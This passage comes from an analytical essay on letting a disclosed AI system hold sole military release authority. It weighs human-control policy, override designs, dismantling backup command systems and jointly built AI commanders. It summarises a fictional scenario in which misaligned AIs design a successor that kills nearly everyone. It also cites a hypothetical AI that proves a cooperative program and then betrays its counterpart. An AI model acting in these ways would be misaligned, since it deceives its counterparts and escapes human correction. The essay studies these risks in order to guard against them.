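A verifier hopes to find that no general can order an attack. But most governments want humans to keep control of weapons, and some are trying to write this into law. A host state that gave its AI sole release authority would go against those demands. The state might meet many of them by keeping an override, a power for humans to intervene in what the disclosed system does, but some kinds of override would make the commitment worthless.

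### What governments and the Red Cross want

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let their operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but never defines that phrase, as the Arms Control Association points out. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Operators don't need to be in constant control. An officer who switches on a weapon that picks its own targets may therefore have exercised enough judgment, and a president who switched on an AI commander might claim the same.

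The directive was written for weapons, so it is unclear whether it covers an AI commander. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system. By that definition, an AI that ran the kill chain would be an autonomous weapon.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September. Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority. An AI with sole release authority would break that chain, because it isn't an individual. The order also calls for military AI to be controllable,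 meaning that people can monitor it and correct it when necessary.

The same month, a Senate committee approved more specific rules in a draft defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would need a way to intervene in or terminate a system's actions, and fail-safe mechanisms would have to allow manual control. Manual control goes further than termination because it lets a person give orders in the machine's place. The draft would also forbid the military to use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

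American military planning is partly moving the other way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. In the doctrine, the Pentagon foresees AI that starts actions while humans monitor them, and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

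In November 2024 the presidents of the two largest military powers, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, and it gave neither side a way to check whether the other was complying.

The International Committee of the Red Cross went further in a statement reported by WFTV, urging states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines". It wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest.

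States have not agreed to negotiate such a treaty. They discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that talks will continue for two more years, while a group of government experts develops an instrument and recommends whether it should be binding. A month before the conference ended, 163 states had called for negotiations in a United Nations resolution, but the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. IANS reported in September that those two countries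 had forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets chosen by AI, although the draft still called for human control and judgement.

Supporters of human control rarely define it. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, while Britain's rules refer to "appropriate human oversight". Neither phrase specifies whether humans must be able to order attacks or only to prevent them.

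### Two locks on one launcher

Exclusivity conflicts with all these demands if the host state gives no person a part in the decision to attack. But most of the demands are meant to prevent machines from attacking without a human's agreement, whereas a promise of restraint is meant to prevent humans from launching attacks that the disclosed system hasn't ordered. A launcher could prevent both kinds of attack by firing only if the system had ordered the launch and an officer had approved it.

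The officer could refuse to launch but could not launch alone, so the disclosed system would still be the only controller with release authority. The rival could still rely on the disclosed code, because no attack could happen unless the code ordered it. And no machine would start a nuclear war by itself, which is presumably what Biden and Xi mainly wanted.

Under this arrangement, a president could not order an attack that the machine refused, which conflicts with the American idea of a chain of command and with the Senate committee's requirement for manual control. The arrangement also leaves open how much thought an officer gives to each approval. An officer could approve everything within two seconds without weakening the promise of restraint, but the Red Cross would be unlikely to consider that human control.

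### A power to stop

A stop-only override lets humans block the disclosed system's orders but not issue others in their place. Orders may require an officer's approval, or they may take effect unless someone stops them. Either form can strengthen a promise of restraint, because humans may catch the machine's mistakes.

In the earlier arming game, a verifier that would lose 100 units in an attack could tolerate only about a 3% chance of being attacked. If it thinks there is a 4% chance that the disclosed system will attack by mistake, it arms. But if it also expects the host state's officers to stop three out of four such attacks, the chance falls to 1% and it can remain unarmed.

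An override weakens a threat of retaliation because leaders may stop the strike when the time comes. This matters less when the strike would do more harm. In the border-province example, where the rival would lose 15 from a strike, a one-in-three chance of retaliation was enough to deter it, so the threat still works if leaders would stop the machine up to two times in three. If the rival would lose 105, the threat works even if they would stop it 95% of the time. These figures assume that the rival is safe if it leaves the province alone, and an override makes that easier to believe because officers can halt a mistaken strike.

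The two forms of override have different effects if an enemy kills the officers who hold it. If the launchers need an officer's approval to fire, killing the officers prevents retaliation, so the enemy has a reason to strike them first. If the launchers fire unless an officer stops them, killing the officers removes the last chance of stopping the machine. A state that only promises restraint should prefer the approval form, but one that also relies on retaliation would be tempted by the second form, which is more dangerous after a false alarm.

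### A power to take over

A substitute override lets humans replace the disclosed system's orders with their own. If they can do this at any moment, the system adds little to a promise of restraint, because the verifier can trust the promise only as far as it trusts the host state's leaders. In the arming game, the host state gets 5 by attacking a rival that has held back and 3 by keeping its promise, so its leaders have the same reason to attack as before they installed the AI.

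A threat also becomes about as believable as it would be without the machine, because leaders who regret the threat can order the forces to stand down. But they can still retaliate if an attack destroys the disclosed system, which removes a weakness a rival might otherwise exploit.

### A takeover with notice

A substitute override is less dangerous if it works only after a delay that the other side knows about. Suppose the host state's leaders must notify the verifier 72 hours before they take command, and the disclosed system stays in charge until then. The host state is then promising three days' warning before any human orders an attack.

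If the verifier can arm within three days, a promise with this delayed override is nearly as good as the original. The verifier arms when the notice arrives, so the host state gets 0 by taking over and 3 by leaving the machine in command. But if the verifier needs five days to arm, the host state can attack on the fourth and get 5. The delay therefore has to be longer than the time the verifier needs to arm, and the verifier has a reason to exaggerate that time.

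The notice also has to reach the verifier. If the countdown started as soon as the leaders requested it, they might never send the notice. If it started only after the launchers received the verifier's signed receipt, the verifier could prevent a takeover by never signing, so a neutral state might sign the receipt instead. The launchers would also need clocks that the host state's technicians could not move forward.

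The verifier might see a takeover notice as the first step towards war and strike before the three days are over. The disclosed system could still respond during that time, which should make a strike less tempting. Leaders might also announce a takeover just to pressure a rival, then cancel it on the third day. A rival that had seen several false notices might be slow to react to a real one.

For a threat, the override delay has to be longer than the time between the rival's attack and the retaliation. If the disclosed system strikes back within a day, leaders who need three days to take over cannot stop it in time. But if the code first allows a week for diplomacy, they can start the countdown when the province falls and cancel the strike before it happens.

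### Consent from both states

The two states could instead agree that humans may stop or replace the disclosed system only if both governments sign the order. A promise of restraint would still hold, because the verifier would have no reason to sign an order that removed its own protection.

Correcting faults would be harder, because the host state could fix only those that worried its rival, the verifier. If the system were about to attack the verifier by mistake, the verifier would sign at once. But if the system had mistakenly withdrawn the army from the border, the verifier might refuse because the withdrawal benefited it.

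Joint consent does not protect a threat of retaliation, because a rival that had just taken the province would gladly sign an order cancelling it. The decision would then rest with the host state's leaders, just as it does when they can stop the machine alone. In their analysis of secret contracts, Koçkesen and Ok assumed that the parties could not renegotiate at this stage, but joint consent gives them a procedure for doing so. If the threat were meant to protect an ally, it would make more sense for that ally to hold the second signature. More generally, the second signature should belong to whoever would suffer if the host state broke its commitment.

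American policy would probably rule out requiring a rival's consent to an override, because the American government could then not correct the system by itself and would lack the control that the White House memorandum demands. The memorandum also requires that no adversary be able to disable a military AI or prevent its use, but a rival with one of two required signatures could not do either by itself.

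| Override | Promise of restraint | Threat of retaliation | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-only | Survives, and may become stronger | Weaker if leaders are likely to use it | The state may have no defence while the system is stopped |
| Substitute, at any time | Worth only as much as the leaders' word | Worth about as much as the leaders' word | The rival arms |
| Substitute, after a delay with notice | Survives if the delay exceeds the verifier's preparation time | Survives if retaliation comes before the delay ends | The rival mistakes the notice for the start of an attack |
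| Consent of both states | Survives | No stronger than with a stop-only override | The rival refuses to let the host state fix a fault |

A state that wants only to promise restraint could combine two of these, an immediate stop and a takeover that needs three days' notice. Between the stop and the takeover, its forces would obey nobody, and a rival that knew this might attack. To fill the gap, the state could let an older version of the AI take command, provided it had disclosed and attested that version as well. But the older version might have the same fault, so this protects best against errors introduced by a recent update.

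### Why the override has to be public

An override that both states know about becomes one of the terms of the commitment. In Tennenholtz's game, a host state could submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, arm. If the leaders give 72 hours' notice, obey them.*

The verifier can read the last sentence and decide whether to accept it. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the leaders will take over and attack before it can react, it can still hold back when its possible loss is 10, because at that loss it can tolerate a chance of up to 23%. But if its possible loss is 100, it can refuse the offer or ask for a longer delay.

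If the host state leaves that sentence out of its program but gives its leaders the power anyway, the verifier will be judging a promise the host state never made. The verifier may trust the promise, hold back and be attacked, or it may suspect a hidden override and arm even against a state that has none. If inspectors later find the override, the verifier also has to doubt everything else in the declaration.

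Keeping an override secret is a mistake even if it could only stop attacks, because inspectors who found an undeclared wire to a launcher would struggle to believe it was harmless. When the commitment is a threat, a bluffing state gains by hiding its ability to stop the machine, so the rival should suspect that ability anyway. The host state can always cut the machine's power, as TEE_HEE's operators could, so a claim that nobody can stop it would be hard to believe.

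The host state can make some of its override rules easy to check by writing them into the disclosed code. The attested hash would then cover who may use the override and what it does. An inspector would still have to check any switch outside the computer.

### Can a power to stop become a power to command?

Someone who can block orders selectively has some influence over which attacks take place. If the disclosed system proposed ten targets and the generals blocked nine, they would in effect have chosen the tenth. If the system proposed a new plan after each refusal, they could keep refusing until it proposed the one they wanted. The promise of restraint would still hold, because the generals could choose only among attacks that the disclosed code would order. But the verifier would have to judge the code by the worst attack it might propose, rather than the one it would normally select.

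The wiring also determines whether a human switch can only stop a launch or can start one. In a launcher, engineers can put the stop switch in series with the igniter, so that current has to pass through both the switch and the firing computer's contact. Opening the switch prevents a launch, but closing it does nothing unless the disclosed system has also ordered one. A switch wired in parallel gives the current a route around the computer's contact, so anyone who closed it could fire the missile. Inspectors who opened the launcher could tell the two apart by tracing the wires, although the host state could rewire the switch after they left.

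A stop-only override is harder to design for drones, because a drone whose attack has been cancelled still has to land, and a person who takes the controls to bring it home could fly it into a building. Engineers could give the drone a fixed response to a stop order, such as returning to base or ditching in the sea. That would keep the override stop-only, but it would not provide the manual control that the Senate committee wants.

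Stopping the system can also transfer control to someone else. If the launchers treated a stopped system as a destroyed one, a fallback controller might take over, and any officer with a stop button could then activate the fallback by pressing it. The launchers therefore have to stay locked when the system stops.

### When the machine is wrong or its limits are ignored

A state that cannot correct its AI takes a grave risk. Just Security lists hacking, unexpected interactions with the environment and unintended attacks among the vulnerabilities of autonomous weapons. A stop-only override gives some protection against a system that attacks when it shouldn't, but none against one that fails to respond to an invasion, because stopping it would leave the forces just as passive. Only the power to give other orders can fix that, so the host state has to decide how many days of paralysis it could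 survive. A state with friendly neighbours might accept three, but one whose capital is an hour's drive from a hostile border probably would not.

Commanders might also ignore the limits on an override in a crisis, especially if those limits exist only in a rulebook. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still had to approve each attack. That restriction comes partly from operating procedure, which an air force under pressure could change quickly. If a host state's delay or its ban on human orders were only a regulation, a verifier should expect its leaders to break it in a crisis.

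Limits built into the launchers would be harder to ignore than a written rule, because somebody would have to rebuild the launchers to remove them. A written rule may still help a little, since an officer who knows that an order to bypass the lock is illegal has a reason to refuse it, and perhaps to report it. But he would be refusing his own government in the middle of a crisis, so the verifier could not count on it.

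### Proving that only humans can fire

If the Geneva experts produce a binding instrument that requires human control, governments will have to prove almost the reverse of exclusivity. Let H be the set of people with authority to order an attack. For every weapon w, the set R(w) of controllers it would obey must contain only members of H. A hidden program in R(w) violates this rule, just as a hidden general violates exclusivity, and it can gain control of the weapon by the same routes, such as a software update or a setting for lost radio contact.

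A dispute about the Libyan civil war suggests how hard it would be to prove whether a human controlled an attack. Just Security describes a 2021 United Nations report on the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating forces when it had no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. A drone that can attack with or without an operator looks the same either way, and there was no sealed record of an operator's command in this case.

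Human control is easier to guarantee in weapons without a computer in the firing circuit, since no program can turn a mechanical key. In other weapons, human control may be harder to check than exclusivity, because investigators can re-run a program's decision but not an officer's. A video might show an officer pressing the button, but not whether she made the decision or accepted a program's recommendation.

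A host state that installed both locks would have to prove that no officer can fire a launcher without the disclosed system and that the system cannot fire it without an officer. Inspectors could look for evidence of both claims on the same visit, because both depend on what can send current to the igniter.

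## Can a state give up its alternatives instead of proving it has none?

Inspectors cannot rule out a copied key or an undeclared launcher, however many launchers they open. Instead of trying to prove that no second controller exists, a host state could dismantle enough of its old command system to show that any second controller would have too few weapons to matter.

In the earlier arming game, the verifier can afford to hold back as long as its loss L from a hidden attack satisfies

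L ≤ 3q/(1 − q),

where q is the probability that the disclosed system really is in charge. Inspections raise q. Dismantling lowers L, because a hidden controller with fewer weapons does less harm. A verifier left with a 9% doubt, for instance, has to know that the leftover weapons could do no more than about 30 units of harm.

### Missiles cut in pieces

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991. American crews burned out the motors of Pershing missiles, and Soviet crews blew up SS-20s or launched them, while inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty's protocol on elimination also covered the vehicles that carried the missiles. Crews had to cut up the mechanism that raised the missile at places that were not assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt it back together. The START treaty of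 1991 required a state that gave up a missile silo to dig it out to a depth of at least eight metres or blow it up to a depth of at least six, then leave the remains in view of the other side's satellites for 90 days.

These procedures don't carry over easily to command systems. The INF Treaty required both sides to destroy missiles, which are large and slow to build, but let them first remove and keep the nuclear warhead device and the guidance equipment, including its electronics.

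New START, which followed in 2010, also let a state convert a weapon instead of destroying it. The United States altered 56 submarine missile tubes so they could no longer launch missiles, and 41 B-52H bombers so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm the alterations had worked. The destruction of a silo is hard to dispute, but a converted weapon looks much as it did before, and its owner may know how to change it back. Fitting a launcher with a new firing computer would be a conversion, so a host state should expect the same complaint.

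### What is there to dismantle?

Manual controls are the easiest part to deal with. At a missile silo, inspectors could watch technicians remove the launch console, cut the cable to the missile and fill the cable duct with concrete. Crewed aircraft are harder, because the pilot needs controls to fly. Engineers would have to fit the bomb release with a lock that accepts only the disclosed system's signed orders, or the two states would have to exclude crewed aircraft from the commitment.

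To give up its old way of commanding a weapon, a state can have technicians remove and crush the decoder that recognises the old codes. Those codes then unlock nothing, whoever still has them. Destroying radios or codebooks would achieve little, because an army can buy more radios and somebody may have photographed the codebook. TEE_HEE's builders changed a password for the same reason, so that the old one would be useless to anyone who still had it.

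The host state would also replace each launcher's firing computer and destroy the old one in front of witnesses. Suppose the factory's records show that it made 1,150 of the old computers, and inspectors watch technicians crush 1,000 from launchers and 90 from the spares store. The inspectors can't tell whether the other 60 broke years ago or are hidden, but if the records are accurate, no more than 60 launchers could go back to the old computers. The inspectors still wouldn't know whether a second controller exists, but they would have a useful estimate of the most it could command.

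A human command staff is harder to give up. The host state could close its old headquarters, move the staff to other jobs and stop training replacements, and satellites and visitors could confirm some of this. But the former staff would remember how to do their work for years.

### How long would rebuilding take?

A state can rebuild what it has destroyed, so the verifier needs to know how long that would take. In the earlier example, 20 teams of technicians each needed two days to replace the lock on a launcher. Suppose now that they also need old firing computers, that the host state has destroyed its whole stock along with the production line, and that restarting production takes 60 days. These numbers are invented, but they show where the delay falls:

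| Launchers converted | Time if the old parts are in store | Time if the state must first restart production |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 days | 62 days |
| 50 | 5 days | 65 days |
| 1,000 | 100 days | 160 days |

Destroying the parts makes converting five launchers take about 30 times as long, but converting the whole force take less than twice as long. Since the verifier worries most about the smallest useful force, the host state should destroy whatever would delay conversion of the first launcher, such as specialised tools, test equipment and moulds. Reducing the number of technicians would slow a large conversion but hardly affect a small one.

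If the host state kept five of the old computers in a hidden crate, it could convert five launchers in two days, whatever it had done to the factory. Destroying a part also adds no delay if the weapon can work without it, as a missile can if somebody wires a battery and a switch to its igniter. The 60-day delay therefore applies only to weapons with a lock deep inside.

The verifier also has to notice the rebuilding. If the verifier needs 30 days to arm, it must discover the work within the first 32 days for a 62-day delay to protect it. It might notice a reopened factory in that time, but it could easily miss a small workshop.

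### Why an expensive gesture proves little

A host state that scraps billions of dollars' worth of command posts may still fail to reassure its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by researchers at the institutes GovAI and IAPS, examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It concludes that sunk costs, which a state pays whatever it does later, are poorly suited to the task. An aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one when its rivals relax, so it will pay at least as much to look peaceful.

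The arming game gives the same result. Suppose looking trustworthy lowers a state's payoff by c. If the verifier trusts it, an honest state ends up with 3 − c and a state that plans to attack ends up with 5 − c. Without that trust, both get 0. An honest state would therefore accept a loss of up to 3 and a dishonest one up to 5, so a gesture that lowered the payoff by 4 would make sense only for the state that was planning to attack.

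A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its word works better. The paper considers escrow, in which a state hands over assets and gets them back only if it keeps its commitment. In the arming game, a deposit worth more than 2 would make attacking less profitable than honesty. But the paper acknowledges that a war that left one state dominant might be worth far more to that state than any deposit.

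The most reassuring measure the paper discusses is what it calls a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the feared behaviour difficult or impossible later. Witnessed destruction qualifies if the state destroys something it would need for an attack, but scrapping obsolete command posts that it had already replaced would be only a sunk cost. Foreclosure also constrains later governments, which a president's good intentions cannot do. If a peaceful president has her technicians crush the decoders, her successor cannot use them.

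Foreclosure does not remove the need to search for alternatives that a state has left out. According to the paper, a rival would have to believe that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that no others exist, and both claims are difficult to verify. The paper argues that the prospects are better with rivals that are uncertain to begin with, because a modest increase in confidence may be enough to stop them attacking first. A commitment may also need to last only until the balance of power has changed. If so, making the alternatives slow to rebuild could work almost as well as a permanent limit.

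### Building one commander together

A different approach is to create the disclosed system jointly, so that neither state has to trust a machine the other has built. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to an online mailing list, suggested something similar for two AIs that want to cooperate. Instead of trading with each other, they could build a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. If the first AI values outcomes by U₁ and the second by U₂, the new one maximises

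αU₁ + (1 − α)U₂,

where the two settle the weight α by bargaining. Each needs to check the new AI only once, while they build it. Dai thought this seemed much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

Handing over the assets is the step that matters for exclusivity. *Proof of Collusion* reproduces an exchange in which a writer called Nisan describes how an AI could cheat without this step. The AI writes a cooperative program, proves everything the other side wants to know about it, then ignores the program and betrays the other side. Nisan thought that secure processors and audits of chip factories, among other measures, might prove that the AI and the program are the same. Dai's transfer makes that proof less important, because an AI that has given away all its assets can do little harm, whatever code it runs. However, a state that kept a few launchers could still do some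 harm.

Dai did not say how the transfer would proceed. Two states could transfer their forces in stages, each placing a tenth under the joint system at a time, so that neither got far ahead of the other. They could also program the system to defend each state with that state's own weapons until both transfers were complete, so that a state would be no worse off than before if its rival stopped halfway.

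*AI 2027*, a work of fiction written as a forecast, includes a deal of this kind. In the story, the United States and China have built huge arsenals by 2029. They agree to replace their most advanced AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which the two old AIs design together along with its hardware. Each country then replaces its chips under international monitoring.

An appendix to the story explains why neither side would cheat partway through. If a state backs out when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its rival's. Assume that the two sides are equally strong and that strength is proportional to infrastructure. Once a fraction x has changed over, the cheat is outnumbered by

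(1 + x) to (1 − x).

At 30% the ratio is 130 to 70, or a little under two to one, and at 90% it is 19 to one. The early stages offer the least protection, since at 5% the ratio is close to even. The formula also works badly for nuclear weapons, because a state that had transferred 950 of its 1,000 launchers would be outnumbered 39 to one but could still fire the other 50.

According to the appendix, both sides could easily hide data centres, but once most of a country's infrastructure runs the new AI, the treaty would require that infrastructure to find and expose them. A military version might be quite effective. If the disclosed system ran the host state's radars, supply depots and communications, and its code required it to report undeclared forces to the verifier, a cheating government would have to hide its second army from the AI commanding its declared forces, though it could much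 more easily hide a general with a copied key.

In the story, the two old AIs have goals their makers never intended, and the successor they design serves those goals. It has no rival, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. The danger is real for any state that gives up its other controllers, because it also gives up its means of resisting the remaining one if that one is faulty. According to the appendix, nobody can yet reliably make an AI follow a treaty. If the two governments have their existing AIs design the new system instead of engineers, those AIs could also build in flaws that no engineer would notice.

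A Lawfare article proposes a more modest joint project. It argues that disarmament is much harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons, and that the United States and China should instead set up and run the world's best AI laboratory together. Such a laboratory could give both countries' engineers a detailed understanding of a shared model, but it would not stop either government from commanding its forces with a different one. A state may also have several advanced models to choose from. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another fictional scenario, three American companies have AIs only a month apart, so replacing the best one would leave two close substitutes.

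### Hardware that both sides have built

The two states could also try to enforce the arrangement through hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small processor that sits beside an AI chip in a sealed enclosure. It can make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do, and it could be set to block work that breaks agreed rules. Blocking matters in military systems because, as Aarne and Petrie warn, a state can stop the verification at any time if the hardware only verifies.

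A rule that let a military's AI chips run only the disclosed code could prevent the host state from using them for a second AI, but it would not restrict a human general or a simple relay station. A second commander might also need very little computing, and Aarne and Petrie expect that people could still get small amounts that are unregistered. They think such small amounts are acceptable because the most powerful models, which need far more, are likely to be the main danger.

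Their ideas about how rivals can trust a device are more useful for launchers. The rivals could examine an existing design, but they would worry about hidden weaknesses like those people have suspected the National Security Agency of putting into two American encryption standards. They could design a new device together and make each side justify every choice. Or each side could supply its own version of a part, and the device would lock itself if the two versions disagreed.

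The third method would suit a firing computer. A launcher could contain two such computers, one from each state, and fire only if both accepted the disclosed system's signature. If the host state had hidden a second key in its own computer, the rival's computer would reject any order signed with that key. An enclosure would still have to stop technicians from bypassing both computers. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, with each side making one.

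The same arrangement could also let the rival disable the launcher. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc supplying the processor for another bloc's chips might build in flaws that let it restrict them. A rival's firing computer might also contain a secret way to block every order. The promise of restraint would still hold, but the host state might discover during a war that its missiles didn't work. The rival would in effect have the veto that an ally held under the Thor agreement.

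### When are fifty launchers too few to matter?

None of these methods is certain to reach the last few launchers, so the verifier has to decide how many it can ignore. Suppose it starts with a 20% suspicion that a second force of a particular size exists, and inspectors then open 60 of the 1,000 declared launchers and find nothing wrong. Using the payoffs of the arming game, the verifier can then accept these losses:

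| Size of the suspected force | Chance that it exists after the inspection | Greatest loss the verifier can accept | Loss per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 launchers | 1% | about 290 | about 6 |
| 5 launchers | 15% | about 16 | about 3 |
| 1 launcher | 19% | about 13 | about 13 |

If each launcher holds a conventional missile that would do half a unit of extra harm, the verifier can hold back in all three cases, because fifty such missiles would do 25 units of extra harm, far below the limit of 290. If each holds a nuclear missile that would do 50 units of harm, the verifier should arm in all three cases, even if it suspects only one. To accept the risk of a single such missile, it would need to reduce its suspicion to below 6%, which would require inspectors to open about 760 launchers.

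A second force of 50 weapons is therefore small enough to ignore if the weapons are dangerous mainly in large numbers. A general who secretly controlled 50 tanks or howitzers could start a bloody incident at the border, but he could not conquer a country, which takes thousands of vehicles with fuel, ammunition and air cover. The same is true of most short-range missiles and small drones. Inspectors can't ignore even a few nuclear or biological weapons, or a team of hackers who can shut down a power grid, because one successful attack may be a catastrophe.

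Hidden computing is easier to tolerate than hidden nuclear launchers. Another appendix to *AI 2027* estimates that a secret cluster with 5% of a country's former computing could do AI research only about 5% as fast, which might not matter for some time. But 5% of an arsenal of 1,000 nuclear missiles could destroy most of a country's large cities.

The danger from leftover weapons also depends on their target. Fifty conventional missiles could not defeat an army, but they might destroy its only command bunker. If each state put its own forces under a single AI, it would become more vulnerable to the other's leftover weapons.

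### Would a single commander invite attack?

The main objection to giving up alternatives is that when a state scraps its backup command systems in front of witnesses, its enemies learn that one well-aimed strike might be enough to cut off its control of its forces.

The danger is smaller if both states give up their alternatives at the same time. Suppose each transfers 100 launchers in each of ten stages. If one state fails to complete a stage, the other can stop, having transferred at most 100 more launchers than the first. Once both have finished, the rival could strike the host state's bunker only through its disclosed system, whose code the host state has read, or with weapons it had kept back. But cheating is harder to deter in the last stage, because the other state has no later transfers to withhold. A third country that has disclosed nothing could also still attack either of them.

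Several attested copies of the system would help too, although each copy is another place where someone might steal the key. If an attack has a 90% chance of destroying each bunker, as before, the host state needs 22 bunkers for a 90% chance that at least one survives. If it puts the copies on trucks or aircraft, and the attack has only a 50% chance of destroying each, four are enough.

The host state could also leave some of its forces out of the commitment. Suppose its 1,000 launchers hold nuclear missiles with one warhead each, its rival has 400 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. The host state could destroy the rival's whole force with 800 missiles. If it places 900 missiles under the disclosed system and leaves 100 on submarines under human command, those 100 can destroy at most 50 silos, leaving the rival 350 missiles to retaliate with. The host state could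 also retaliate from its submarines if an enemy destroyed the disclosed system, so enemies would have much less to gain by attacking it.

In exchange, the host state has to give up the claim that its officers cannot start a nuclear war. It can claim only that they cannot disarm the rival by starting one. The rival has to rely on ordinary deterrence against the submarines, as nuclear powers already do. There is some precedent for accepting such limits. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that at times during the Cold War the United States shaped its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

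The weaker promise is also much easier to verify. If inspectors missed five irregular launchers among the 900, the host state's officers could destroy 52 silos instead of 50, which would hardly affect the rival. Even a second force of 50 launchers, which a sample of 60 would probably expose, would raise the number of silos destroyed only to 75 and leave the rival 325 missiles. But the promise helps only a rival with a large arsenal. A country with 30 missiles in silos would gain nothing from it, because the submarines alone could destroy them all.
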